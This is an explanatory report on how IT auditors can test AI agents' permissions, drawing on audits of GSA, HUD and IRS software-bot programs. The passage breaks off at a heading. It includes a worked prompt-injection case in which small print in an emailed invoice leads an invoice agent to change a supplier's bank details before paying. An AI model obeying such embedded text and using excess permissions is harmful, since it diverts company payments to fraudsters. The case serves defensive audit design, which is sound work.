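# Auditing AI agent permissions with IT general controls, segregation of duties and the lessons of software-bot audits

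## What IT auditors test and what an AI agent is

An audit of an AI agent's permissions establishes what the agent can do in a company's systems, who allowed it to, and whether the controls around it worked during the period under review. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Some companies now let agents post invoices, change records and start payments. Financial and IT auditors have examined this work for decades when people or ordinary programs did it, and they have settled procedures for it. Those procedures rest on assumptions about the account holder that are not all true of an agent.

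### Why auditors test IT general controls

Much of the checking behind a company's financial reports happens inside software. An application control operates within one business process. For example, an accounting system may refuse to post an invoice unless it matches a purchase order and a record that the goods arrived. To rely on this check, an auditor needs to know that it worked reliably all year, not just on the day of the test. A programmer could have switched it off in March and back on in April. A clerk with too much access could have edited the purchase order to fit the invoice, or a failed overnight job could have left half the goods receipts out of the comparison. IT general controls apply to the systems that other controls run on, and govern how programs change, who has access and how operations run. If they are weak, a correct result on one day is poor evidence about the rest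 of the year.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. Under its standard for auditing internal control, *AS 2201*, an automated control generally carries less risk than one a person performs, but only if the relevant general controls work. If they do, and the automated control has not changed since the auditor last tested it, the auditor may carry the earlier conclusion forward without repeating the tests. The "test of one", in which an auditor tests an automated control once per type of transaction, rests on similar reasoning.

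The accounting firm BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* divides general controls into four domains: user access, program change, computer operations and program development. BDO sees no need for new domains when a company adopts AI, but the existing ones have to cover more components, such as the model itself, the pipelines that feed it data, the software that routes work to it, and agents. Drawing on 2026 guidance from the internal control body COSO, BDO adds that these controls matter more where management relies on an AI system's output without redoing the check. This is a sensible way to decide what is in scope, but it leaves open whether a control designed for people or fixed programs still works when an agent uses the account.

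### Where the duty comes from

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404(a) (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*) requires a company's annual report to state management's responsibility for internal control over financial reporting and to assess whether that control is effective at year-end. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment, and AS 2201 governs how the auditor does so. The auditor starts from the financial statements, finds the accounts that could be materially wrong, traces how transactions reach them and tests the controls along the way. Whether an AI agent is in scope therefore depends on the transactions it handles, so the audit would very likely cover an agent that posts invoices but probably not one that drafts meeting notes.

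Fewer companies may soon need the auditor's attestation. It now applies broadly to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares, with exemptions for some that have low revenue or a recent listing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, proposed in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (May 2026) to limit it to the largest companies. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of registrants would be newly exempt, according to *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The threshold would rise to $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of reporting, and about 81% of reporting companies would fall below it, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Those companies account for only about 6.5% of the market's publicly held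 shares by value, so the attestation would still cover most of the market's value. The SEC has yet to adopt final rules. Management's own assessment under section 404(a) is a separate duty, and at an exempt company, management and its internal auditors would have to test an agent themselves.

### How FISCAM arranges the controls

Auditors of US federal bodies use the *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), or FISCAM. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, publishes the manual and revised it in June 2026 with the council of federal inspectors general. Private companies do not have to follow FISCAM, but it is public and unusually explicit about how one control supports another.

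FISCAM distinguishes user controls, which people perform while working with a system, from application controls and general controls. It divides general controls into direct ones, which cover the applications, interfaces and databases of a particular business process, and indirect ones, which cover the wider environment. GAO warns that weaknesses in the indirect controls can impair the direct ones or allow them to be circumvented. For example, a company might review every change to its invoice-matching program but keep the administrator password for the underlying server in a shared file.

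For planning and testing, the manual sorts all these controls into six categories. Each category is divided into critical elements, then control objectives, then illustrative controls. Auditors may use the illustrative controls but may not treat them as requirements for the audited body. The examples in the right-hand column below come from an ordinary process for paying suppliers and are not GAO's.

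| FISCAM category | What the controls do | Example in paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Business process controls | Keep transactions complete, accurate and valid from input to output | An invoice must match a purchase order before it posts |
| Security management | Set policy, assign responsibility and monitor the other controls | A named manager answers for each account |
| Access controls | Limit who can enter a system and what they can do there | Two clerks, and nobody else, can edit bank details |
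| Segregation of duties | Split critical stages of a process between parties | The clerk who adds a supplier cannot release its payments |
| Configuration management | Control changes to software, hardware and settings | Nobody alters the matching rule without a test and a second reviewer |
| Contingency planning | Keep operations going and recover after a disruption | Staff can rebuild the payables ledger from a backup |

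GAO describes the methodology as technology neutral, meaning that auditors can apply it to many kinds of system unchanged. That seems right for the order of work, but some of the definitions fit an agent better than others. FISCAM's glossary defines a "user" as an individual or system process with authority to access a system, so access controls cover an agent's account. But the definition of segregation of duties refers to work that one "individual" should not control, and a user control is one that people perform. If an agent compares an invoice with a purchase order and decides that a small difference does not matter, the comparison is not a user control in GAO's sense. It fits better as an application control, since software performs it, but it involves a judgment that an ordinary matching program does not make.

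### Design, implementation and operation

An information system (IS) controls assessment under FISCAM examines a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness. For example, a company may require its treasurer to release every payment above $10,000. To assess design, the auditor asks whether the rule would meet its objective if everyone followed it. It might for large payments, but it wouldn't stop a false invoice for $9,900, so the auditor would have to look for another control over smaller payments. To assess implementation, the auditor checks whether the rule exists in practice, such as a limit enforced by the payment system, or only in a policy document. To assess operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control worked as designed throughout the period, considering whether it was applied at the relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or by what means.

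AS 2201 has separate tests for design and operating effectiveness, both worded as if a person performs the control. In the design test, auditors assume that "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence" carry out the control. In the operating test, they check whether the person performing it has both. An agent's authority is only the permissions somebody gave its account. Its competence is a matter of how well it has performed on past cases, and that record may not carry over to a new version of the model.

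The standard also ranks the ways an auditor can gather evidence. Asking questions gives the weakest evidence and is never enough on its own. Watching the work, inspecting documents and performing the control again give progressively stronger evidence. Auditors often combine these methods in a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records. An AI agent's written explanation of why it posted an invoice would count, at best, as an answer to an auditor's question, so it would not be enough on its own.

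Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control, such as the treasurer's release, aims to stop an error or fraud before it happens. A detective control aims to find one that has already happened, as when an accountant compares the month's payments with the bank statement. According to AS 2201, effective systems often combine the two. The balance matters more as the work speeds up, because fast software can make many errors before a monthly comparison finds them.

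### Four kinds of account holder

Auditors already deal with three kinds of account holder: employees, conventional programs and, more recently, software bots. Conventional programs log in through service accounts, which are accounts that software uses in place of a person. Software bots follow fixed scripts to operate other applications as a person would, by filling in fields and pressing buttons. The industry calls this robotic process automation (RPA).

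In an AI agent, software sends a language model the owner's standing instructions, the task and any incoming material. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a purchase order. The software carries out the request with the permissions of the agent's account and returns the result as text. The model then chooses the next step, rather than following a sequence a developer wrote in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names two differences between an agent and an ordinary service account: the agent chooses its actions while running, from inputs its developer never saw, and it can delegate to other agents.

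| | Employee | Program with a service account | Software bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides the next step? | The employee, within a job | The developer, in advance | The script's author, in advance | The language model, during the task |
| Does the same input give the same action? | Usually | Yes, if code and data are unchanged | Yes, if the script and the screens are unchanged | Not reliably |
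| Can text it reads redirect it? | Yes, through deception | Not normally | Not normally | Yes, through prompt injection |
| How fast does it work? | Human speed | Machine speed | Machine speed, within the limits of the screens | Machine speed |
| Does it bear responsibility? | Yes | No, its owner does | No, its owner does | No, its owner does |

Bots and agents often use service accounts too, so an auditor may not be able to tell from a list of accounts whether a fixed program, a bot or an agent uses a particular one.

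In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) attribute the variability in the table to randomness in how the model selects its output and to drift in the accumulated context. They argue that a valid credential can establish which agent has logged in but cannot guarantee what it will do next. Employees' behavior varies too, but they work at human speed, and the auditor can interview them and the company can discipline them.

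Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material and treats some of its text as an instruction. This happens because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on together, as text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

An agent has no legal personhood, so responsibility has to rest with people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends making system owners, approvers or control owners accountable in advance, rather than looking for someone to blame after a failure. Even clearly assigned accountability depends on knowing which account holder acted. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses an employee's login, every later log shows the agent's actions as the employee's. Identity systems made for agents might fix this, but the *International AI Safety Report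 2025* (2025) judged late that year that they were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

Researchers disagree about how far existing identity and access controls can work for agents. South and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, treat an agent that connects to outside services as a client application, to which the usual principles of authentication (proving who is calling) and authorization (deciding what the caller may do) apply in full. Otsuka and colleagues hold that identity infrastructure for agents cannot be an extension of what exists for humans. For an auditor, these positions are closer than they sound. If an account has no permission to edit bank details, and the agent has no other route to them, then the agent cannot edit them, whatever text it has read. Established controls are strongest at setting this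 limit on what an agent can do, and give much less assurance about which permitted actions it will take.

In practice, an agent's permissions are often too broad. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of regulated finance, describes agents running on service accounts whose permissions far exceeded what any one task required. Access reviews then found permissions that no job role could justify, because the role-based model assumed an employee with defined duties. This was an adverse audit finding even without an attack. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

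### The invoice agent

A single case makes these differences easier to follow through an audit. The company, the agent and all the figures are invented. The agent handles 4,000 supplier invoices a month, or 48,000 a year, through one service account. It has six tools, with which it can:

- read the invoice mailbox;
- look up purchase orders and goods receipts;
- edit supplier records, including bank details;
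- post invoices;
- propose payments;
- email suppliers.

A treasurer releases payments above $10,000. Smaller ones go out automatically.

When a supplier emails an invoice for less than $10,000, the agent reads it, looks up the order and the goods receipt, posts the invoice and proposes the payment. The payment goes out without anyone at the company having looked at the invoice. If the goods receipt shows fewer items than the invoice, the agent might email the supplier to ask why, or it might decide that the difference is too small to matter. Its choice might differ from one run to the next, even with the same documents.

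Suppose that the attached invoice also contains a line of small print saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the reader should update the record before paying. A conventional program would store the line as text or discard it, but the agent may treat it as an instruction, and it has the tool to carry it out. If it did, the system log would show an authorized account making a change that its permissions allow.

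## What audits of software bots found

Software bots are more like AI agents than any other account holders that auditors already know. They do clerical work at machine speed, often unsupervised. Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside US federal agencies, have reviewed bot programs at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for other agencies. Many of the problems they found had little to do with how bots work and could occur with agents too.

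### How an organization runs a bot

Suppose the company with the invoice agent had used a software bot instead. The process owner, the head of accounts payable, would describe each step of the task in a design document, and a developer would turn the document into a script. The script might open each invoice, copy the supplier number and amount into the accounting system, and compare them with the purchase order. It would post the invoice if they matched the order and leave it for a clerk if they didn't. After testing, an administrator would move the script onto the platform that runs the company's bots.

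GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), the agency's policy on bots, distinguishes attended bots from unattended ones. An attended bot runs under the login of the person who starts it, called the custodian. An unattended bot runs without human involvement and has its own service account. GSA keeps the account's password in a credential store, software that holds passwords and changes them frequently. Several unattended bots may share one account if they need the same permissions, but a bot with more permissions than a standard user must have a separate account. Sharing makes an auditor's work harder because a log entry may show only the account, not which bot used it.

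Before a bot goes live at GSA, its project team fills in a questionnaire about what the bot does. A security officer can approve a simple bot, but the program's security manager must approve a complex one. GSA treats an approved bot as a regular user of its network and of the applications the bot works in.

The usual reference for the surrounding controls is the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020). GSA founded this community in 2019. Its chair when the guide came out was GSA's chief financial officer, whose office also builds bots for most of GSA. The guide is advice, and agencies do not have to follow it. It recommends more controls as a program grows. A pilot with fewer than five bots needs little more than a design document, some goals and a security approval. With five to twenty bots, an agency should give each bot a unique identifier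 and keep its development, test and production environments separate. Beyond twenty, it should also:

- keep a log of the credentials that developers hold;
- record who has worked on each bot, and who its custodians were;
- store activity logs where nobody can tamper with them;
- check that bots keep to their schedules and do not repeat each other's tasks.

The community's guide also applies segregation of duties to building the bot. One person could write, test and run a bot within days, so the guide recommends dividing these tasks among three parties. It also recommends that the administrator who runs the finished bot have no access to the environment where developers write the code. Without that split, one person at the invoice company could change the script to skip the purchase-order check for a single supplier and run it the same afternoon. For large transactions, the guide suggests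 building a human approval into the bot's workflow, even though this slows the process.

### The audit of GSA's bots

GSA began using bots in 2018. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and had retired 24, so its program was large enough to need nearly everything in the community's guide. Its office of inspector general (OIG) audited the program between October 2022 and March 2024 and published *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* in August 2024.

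The auditors used their judgment to select 20 of the active bots and read the security plan for each of the 16 systems in which those bots worked. For all 24 retired bots, they analyzed the records of who had held access and when GSA had removed it. They also interviewed program staff and GSA's chief information security officer.

GSA's bot policy of March 2020 required three kinds of monitoring, and the program carried out none of them:

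- **Baseline monitoring** was supposed to alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than its authorization covered. GSA never developed the ability to do this.
- **Weekly log reviews** were the job of the custodians, who had to look for errors in each bot's logic and processing. Program managers told the auditors that custodians had never had access to the logs.
- **Annual reviews** were supposed to examine each bot's security controls and activities and decide whether GSA should keep using it. The program did not complete them.

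An auditor who read only the policy might have judged the design reasonable, since it combined an automatic alarm, frequent checks by someone who knew the bot, and a yearly decision on whether to continue. The failures were in implementation and operation. An auditor who asked one custodian to open the previous week's log would have found the operating failure in minutes.

The next finding concerned the systems the bots worked in. Each federal system has a security plan that describes its connections and how its controls protect it. GSA's policy required the plan to list every bot that used the system and to explain, among other things:

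- how the system's owner manages bot accounts, if differently from other accounts;
- how the owner handles a bot's permissions, if they differ from its custodian's;
- whether the bot logs in with its own credentials or its custodian's;
- when those credentials change.

None of the 16 plans described bot access as the policy required. Seven did not mention bots, and ten did not list and authorize the bots' service accounts. GSA OIG cautions that its results cannot be projected to other systems because it used a judgmental sample. However, only 21 GSA systems interacted with bots, so about three-quarters of their plans fell short even if the other five complied.

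GSA also had no process for removing people's access when it retired a bot. The program's director said nobody had considered how to retire bots when the program was set up. GSA did not remove access within 14 days for 55 of the 56 custodians of the 24 retired bots, and eight still had access at the time of the audit. Two custodians kept access for more than four months to a retired bot that had handled social security numbers, and seven kept access to another bot with similar data for almost ten months. Thirteen developers had worked on the retired bots, and the director said GSA had not removed any developer's access to those bots or to the systems and data behind them.

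Program managers had also made informal, undocumented requests to remove access, and could not show that three of the custodians had lost it. A company can therefore turn off a bot and still leave dozens of people with access to the data it used.

### How GSA responded

In February 2023, four months into the audit, GSA published a new version of its bot policy that removed the three monitoring requirements and changed the instructions for updating security plans to "suggested actions". Program managers told the auditors that many of the old requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In the policy's change record, GSA described part of the revision as aligning documentation requirements with current practice. GSA had already dropped the requirement to update security plans for simple bots in March 2020.

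The managers may have been partly right, because reading logs by hand every week is laborious and a control that nobody can perform gives no protection. GSA OIG objected that GSA removed the requirements in reaction to the audit, without comprehensively assessing what the program needed. After the change, an auditor comparing the program with its policy would find no missed log reviews, even though staff were reading the logs no more than before.

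GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer accepted all seven recommendations but did not entirely agree with the finding. In a reply quoted in FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program*, GSA said that there was no federal guidance on bots and that it had so far avoided any bot-related security incidents. The lack of federal guidance does not explain why GSA missed the monitoring requirements, because those requirements were its own. GSA also had limited grounds for saying there had been no incidents, since it neither monitored its bots nor let custodians see the logs.

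GSA had a better argument about the 14-day rule. Its access policy requires someone to notify account managers within 14 days when an account is no longer needed, and GSA pointed out that this is not a deadline for removing access. On that reading, the figure of 55 out of 56 is based on a stricter test than the one in the policy. GSA added that it disables retired bots promptly, which would limit what a former custodian could do with one. But on either reading, it is a problem that custodians kept access for months and developers never lost it, especially as they could still reach the underlying systems. In June 2023 GSA introduced a 30-day limit for removing custodians' access, but not developers' access.

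On the security plans, GSA gave way and said that it would restore the requirement.

GSA OIG still lists four of the seven recommendations as open. The three that GSA has closed called for new rules or procedures, such as a process for removing the access of custodians and developers. Most of the open ones call for checks. GSA still has to show its auditors that it has assessed whether the policy's monitoring controls are well designed and implemented, that it enforces the policy, and that it has reviewed existing security plans for missing bots and outdated controls. This pattern is not surprising, since writing a procedure is usually easier than showing that people follow it.

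GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) found that GSA had taken appropriate corrective action on its bots, but that review followed up a different audit. That audit, from November 2023, found that GSA could not support its claim that bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year, because it had not checked the savings with the bots' users.

### Whether a bot can do only what its script says

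GSA disputed GSA OIG's statement that a bot could erroneously delete or overwrite thousands of records before GSA noticed. GSA said its controls made this "technically impossible" and did not let a bot delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". The auditors answered that they had been describing a general risk, drawn from the community's guide, not reporting a finding about GSA.

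In its guide, the Federal RPA Community of Practice considers bots less risky than human users from a strict compliance standpoint, since they "can only do what they are programmed to do". But it also warns that a single bot can process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, so flawed logic can do a great deal of damage.

GSA's argument is strong for a scripted bot. Suppose the invoice bot's account has permission to change suppliers' bank details, which its task does not require. The script has no step that changes them, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading it before it goes live. This stays true for every invoice until somebody edits the script. If an invoice's small print lists a new bank account, the supplier's bank details stay the same, because the bot copies only the fields its developer specified. The bot will not use the excess permission on its own, but the permission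 is still a weakness because a developer could add a step that uses it or a thief could steal the account's password.

The argument is weaker against errors in the script itself. If the developer had programmed the bot to take the supplier number from the wrong column, it could follow its script exactly and still post up to 4,000 invoices a month to the wrong suppliers. GSA's controls may catch such errors, but the claim that a bot only follows its program does not show that they would.

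The argument does not hold for an AI agent, which might use an excess permission that a bot would leave unused. A reviewer has no script to search for the step that changes bank details, and the small print that the bot ignored might be enough to make the invoice agent change them. Testing can show how often the agent resists such text, but cannot establish that it always will. To get the assurance that GSA claimed for its bots, the company would have to remove the tool or the permission.

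GSA's own policy makes a similar distinction. It describes bots as giving predictable results and allows bots to use AI only by exception, with additional approval from the program's security manager and the chief information security officer. Under the policy, a bot that uses AI may also require changes to the security plan and controls of the system that runs it.

### Reviews at HUD and the IRS

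HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) found that HUD's much smaller program had several of the same problems as GSA's. It was an evaluation rather than an audit, and it examined both the program's controls and whether the program was worth its cost.

HUD reported that it had 14 bots in use in March 2022, saving 13,644 working hours a year. The evaluators asked the offices that were meant to be using them and found only seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours. The offices had abandoned two others before ever using them. Three more were reportedly finished, but nobody had used them yet. The last two ran as part of another bot's process, so HUD had counted them twice. The central IT office did not know that one bot was doing real work in an environment meant only for development and testing.

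HUD's platform could store central logs of what the bots did, but it was not storing them, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor running the platform had realized this. HUD had also skipped the annual assessments that its own policy required. At GSA, custodians could not access the logs.

HUD, too, had left access in place after it was no longer needed. It endorsed least privilege, the rule that an account holds only the permissions its task needs, in its guidelines for developers, but the guidelines contained no procedure for reviewing or removing access. HUD had given one employee access to test a bot, then abandoned the project, and the employee still had the access more than two years later. HUD's list of who could enter one part of the system also didn't show that five users could change things as well as view them.

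HUD OIG also found an attended bot that logged in to a database with a machine account, although HUD's rules required it to use the login of the employee running it. As a result, nobody could readily trace its searches to that employee, and the bot might have given the employee access to information they had no right to see. HUD's rule makes sense for a scripted bot, because the employee starts it, its steps are fixed, and it can reach only what the employee can. It would be a poor rule for an agent, because the agent's own choices would appear in the logs as the employee's.

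The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed the agency's bot program while it was still getting started. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) was mainly about savings, costs and management, so it offers no evidence either way about whether IRS bots had too much access. It found that in July 2020 the program had no approved charter, no management plan and no operating model to set standards for development, testing and controls. Managers had decided in January that the IRS's normal method for developing systems did not suit bots, but by July they had not implemented another.

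The IRS did better on testing. Its first bot gathers information on whether a prospective contractor is eligible and able to do the work. Staff tested the bot with users before deployment, and TIGTA concluded that the tests covered the key requirements and that the IRS had documented how it resolved the problems found. A bot can be tested well without rules for the whole program, but only if the people involved choose to do it.

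These reviews found weak controls, but none reports that a bot or a former custodian misused its access, and three agencies are not a representative sample. Still, GSA and HUD ran separate programs of very different sizes, and in both, nobody was reading the logs and people kept access they no longer needed.

### Organizational failures that would recur with agents

Some of these failures came from giving people duties without the means to carry them out. GSA's custodians were responsible for logs they could not open. HUD assigned only two federal employees to manage its bots, both of whom had other work, and depended on a contractor whose funding ended in March 2022. A company could easily make the same mistake with an agent by assigning the head of accounts payable to review its activity without giving her the logs or the time. The review would also be a bigger job, because the invoice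 agent makes at least four tool calls for each invoice it pays, which would add about 16,000 entries to its log each month. Unlike a bot's entries, these would not follow a fixed sequence that makes an odd one stand out.

Responsibility was also split between two groups. GSA's program managers knew which systems their bots used, but said that updating those systems' security plans was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority. System staff were responsible for the plans, which often did not mention the bots. Agents will probably make this problem worse, because one agent may use many systems. The team that builds the invoice agent knows which tools it has, while the owner of the supplier database knows which changes to a record are dangerous. Unless someone makes them share what they know, neither will see that the agent can change a supplier's bank details and then propose a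 payment to the new account.

Inaccurate lists are already a problem with AI. *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* (Gliddon, 2026) reports on a review of internal controls at 26 of the largest government agencies in New South Wales, Australia. The state's auditors found that many agencies lacked a full view of their AI use because they did not consistently register every use. The Federal RPA Community of Practice warned in 2020 that employees could easily build bots on their own desktops, outside their agency's rules. Agents that take instructions in ordinary language are likely to be at least as easy to set up without telling anyone.

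Better technology does not solve the problem of retiring agents either. If the invoice company replaces its agent next year, the old service account will still have permission to edit bank details until somebody removes it, and so will any employee who received the same permission to build or test the agent. GSA missed this because nobody had thought at the start about how a bot would be retired. The problem is easy to fix if the company decides before launch who will close the accounts and how soon.

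GSA's rewriting of its policy may be the hardest failure to prevent, because it can look like ordinary maintenance. Controls for agents are new and some will prove impractical, so managers will often have good reasons to change them. Managers can also argue, as GSA did, that they are working in a novel area without official guidance. An auditor can compare successive versions of the policy, list every requirement removed since the agent went live, and ask for the risk assessment behind each removal and the control that replaced the requirement.

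## Listing the agents, their accounts and their owners

Before testing anything else, an auditor needs a list of the company's agents and some assurance that it is complete, because an agent missing from the list can't be sampled. HUD miscounted its bots, and agents are at least as easy to set up unnoticed. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that when people all over a company create agents, it can be hard to establish a complete inventory with someone accountable for each one.

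### Where to look

COSO is a private body sponsored by five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) tells companies to list their active and planned uses of AI, and to run periodic scans or surveys for "shadow AI", which staff use outside formal IT oversight. It leaves open which records to search. No single record covers every agent, so an auditor would compare several:

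- **The identity system** holds the company's accounts and their permissions. It lists the accounts that software uses, but may not show which of them belong to agents.
- **Cloud accounts** are those the company holds with providers of rented computing. Developers often create accounts for software there directly, without going through the central identity system.
- **API keys** are strings of characters that a program presents to another service in place of a login. A key issued by a language model provider is a strong sign that something at the company is calling a model.
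- **Software purchases** include subscriptions that a department bought on a company card. They miss free tools, and agents that a vendor has added to software the company already owns.
- **Connectors** give an AI assistant access to another application, such as a mailbox. Staff can often switch them on themselves, and an administrator can usually export a list of who did so and what access they granted.

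KPMG also suggests asking whether the company keeps an inventory of the products that let people create agents. That inventory is shorter and changes less often than a list of the agents themselves, and the auditor can ask each product's administrator for a list of the agents built with it.

The auditor then matches the records to one another. A subscription with no matching agent, or a key that nobody claims, needs an explanation. It may belong to an ordinary program or to an agent already listed under another name. If it belongs to neither, the list needs a new entry. Some systems also create agents that exist only for one task. Listing each of these would be pointless, so the company should list the configuration that creates them and have each run identified in the logs.

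### What to record

For each use, COSO's inventory records the capability type, owner, objective, data sources, model, place of deployment, criticality, the systems it depends on and its history of changes. The sample entry, for a tool that extracts data from suppliers' invoices, would help a risk manager, but it doesn't record which account the tool uses or what that account can do. It also lists a department, accounts payable operations, as the owner, so it's unclear whom an auditor should ask.

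GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) advises federal agencies on digital workers, meaning software that uses AI to do a person's work. The playbook's record for each one includes a unique identifier, a checkbox that marks the account as a digital worker's, and the full names of two responsible people.

For an audit of permissions, the list needs one line for each pairing of an agent with an account, because one agent may use several accounts and several agents may share one. The invoice agent's line might look like this:

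| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, with a unique identifier |
| Account | One service account, which no other software uses |
| Credentials | Account password and model provider's API key, with the dates they last changed |
| What starts it | An email arriving in the invoice mailbox |
| Tools | Read mailbox; look up orders and receipts; edit supplier records; post invoices; propose payments; email suppliers |
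| Volume and limit | 4,000 invoices a month; payments up to $10,000 go out automatically |
| Model | Vendor, model name and exact version |
| Owner and backup | Head of accounts payable; financial controller |
| Technical custodian | A named systems administrator |
| Dates | Approved, last confirmed by the owner, retired |

### Testing whether the list is complete

Auditors check a warehouse by tracing some items from the stock records to the shelves and others from the shelves to the records. A list of agents needs the same two tests. In the first, the auditor picks an agent from the list and checks that its account exists, that its tools are the ones listed and that its owner still works there. This test shows whether the entries are accurate, but it cannot reveal agents missing from the list.

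To find agents missing from the list, the auditor starts from the system logs. At the invoice company, grouping the year's log entries by account is better than sampling them at random, because a random sample would mostly lead back to the invoice agent, which posts 48,000 invoices a year. With grouping, an account with three entries gets the same attention as one with thousands. For every account that posted an invoice, changed a supplier record or proposed a payment, the auditor establishes whether a person, a fixed program, a bot or an agent was using it, and checks whether each agent is on the list. The auditor can do the same with the model providers' usage records, tracing each key to an agent.

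The hardest agents to find are those that use an employee's login. Suppose a payables clerk has connected an AI assistant to her account in the accounting system. Her name is on every entry, whether she or the assistant made it. Dozens of edits within a minute, or edits made while she was on leave, might reveal the assistant. The list of connectors is a more direct source, but it won't include an assistant that operates her screen from her computer. The test can therefore support a conclusion that the list of agents is reasonably complete, but it cannot prove that no others exist. It also depends on the logs being complete, which needs a separate test.

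If the auditor finds an unlisted agent, the follow-up should include finding out how it got access as well as adding it to the list, because other unlisted agents may have got access the same way.

### Which agents a financial audit covers

A complete list will include many agents that have nothing to do with the accounts. COSO's guidance, which came out on February 23, 2026, helps to sort them. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, it builds on the framework that companies most commonly use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting. COSO classifies AI by what it does, since product names change too quickly to be useful, and distinguishes eight types of capability:

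| Capability type | What the AI does | Does the invoice agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Captures data from documents and other sources | Yes, it reads emailed invoices |
| Data transformation and integration | Cleans and combines data | Yes, it fits each supplier's layout to the accounting system's fields |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Automates high-volume tasks | Yes, it matches and posts invoices |
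| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Performs multi-step tasks with minimal human input | Yes, it takes an invoice from email to proposed payment |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Produces forecasts, insights or draft analyses | Arguably, when it decides that a difference is too small to matter |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scans activity for anomalies | No |
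| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condenses large volumes of information | No |
| Human–AI collaboration | Assists a person, often through chat | Only if staff can put questions to it |

An audit's scope follows the transactions, so agents that process them or run whole workflows in purchasing, sales or payroll come first. An agent that only summarizes documents can still matter if somebody uses its summaries to prepare an accounting estimate. Giving each agent a single label is risky. COSO's sample entry classes the invoice tool as data extraction and rates it as moderately critical, which would be badly out of date if somebody later let the tool post what it extracts. COSO acknowledges that real uses rarely stay within one type, so it makes sense to record all of an agent's types and base the depth of review on the most consequential one.

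The types alone don't determine the scope of the audit. Deloitte recommends mapping each relevant use to a business process, the key controls in that process and the assertions the use affects. An assertion is a claim implied by the financial statements, for instance that the company received the goods it recorded as purchases. The invoice agent affects this assertion directly because it compares invoices with goods receipts.

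Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works. In COSO's example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents. Management is relying on the AI if a manager approves the posting using only its output, but not if someone repeats the match for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review. When management relies on AI, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, and to keep enough evidence to support the control.

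Nobody repeats the invoice agent's match for invoices under $10,000, so management relies on the agent if management counts that match as a control. Management also relies on the agent for larger payments if the treasurer looks only at the agent's result before releasing them. But an agent can be in scope even if management does not rely on it in COSO's sense. An agent that posts invoices can put wrong amounts in the ledger, even if management relies on other controls to catch them. The auditor therefore has to ask which transactions an agent handles and which controls depend on it.

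### Three ways to give an agent an identity

For each agent in scope, the auditor needs to know whose name appears in the log when the agent acts. That name depends on how the company lets the agent log in.

| | Employee's own login | Shared service account | Own account, acting for a named user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | The employee, whoever or whatever acted | The account, but not which agent used it or who asked | The agent and the user, if the system records both |
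| What the agent can reach | Everything the employee can | Everything that any agent on the account needs | Only what the agent and the user are both allowed to do, if the system checks both |
| How it fails | Nobody can prove whether the employee or the agent made a change | The company cannot trace an action to one agent, or cut that agent off without stopping the rest | The user's name can disappear when one agent calls another |

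Letting an agent use the employee's login is the quickest option to set up. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, notes that an agent on a local user account has broad access and can impersonate the user. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. The agent's access also changes whenever the employee's does. If a clerk moves to the treasury, her agent can then access the company's bank accounts.

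A shared service account separates software activity from human activity, but KPMG warns that it weakens the audit trail. Static API keys cause a similar problem, because anyone who obtains a key can use it.

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. This is the best of the three for an agent that takes requests from staff, though an older accounting system may have room for only one name in its log. It fits the invoice agent less well, because supplier emails start its work rather than employee requests. If the company recorded the head of accounts payable as the user every time, someone reading the log could conclude that she had requested all 48,000 postings. It would be more accurate for the agent to act under its own account, with her on the list as the agent's owner.

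### How a person's authority reaches an agent

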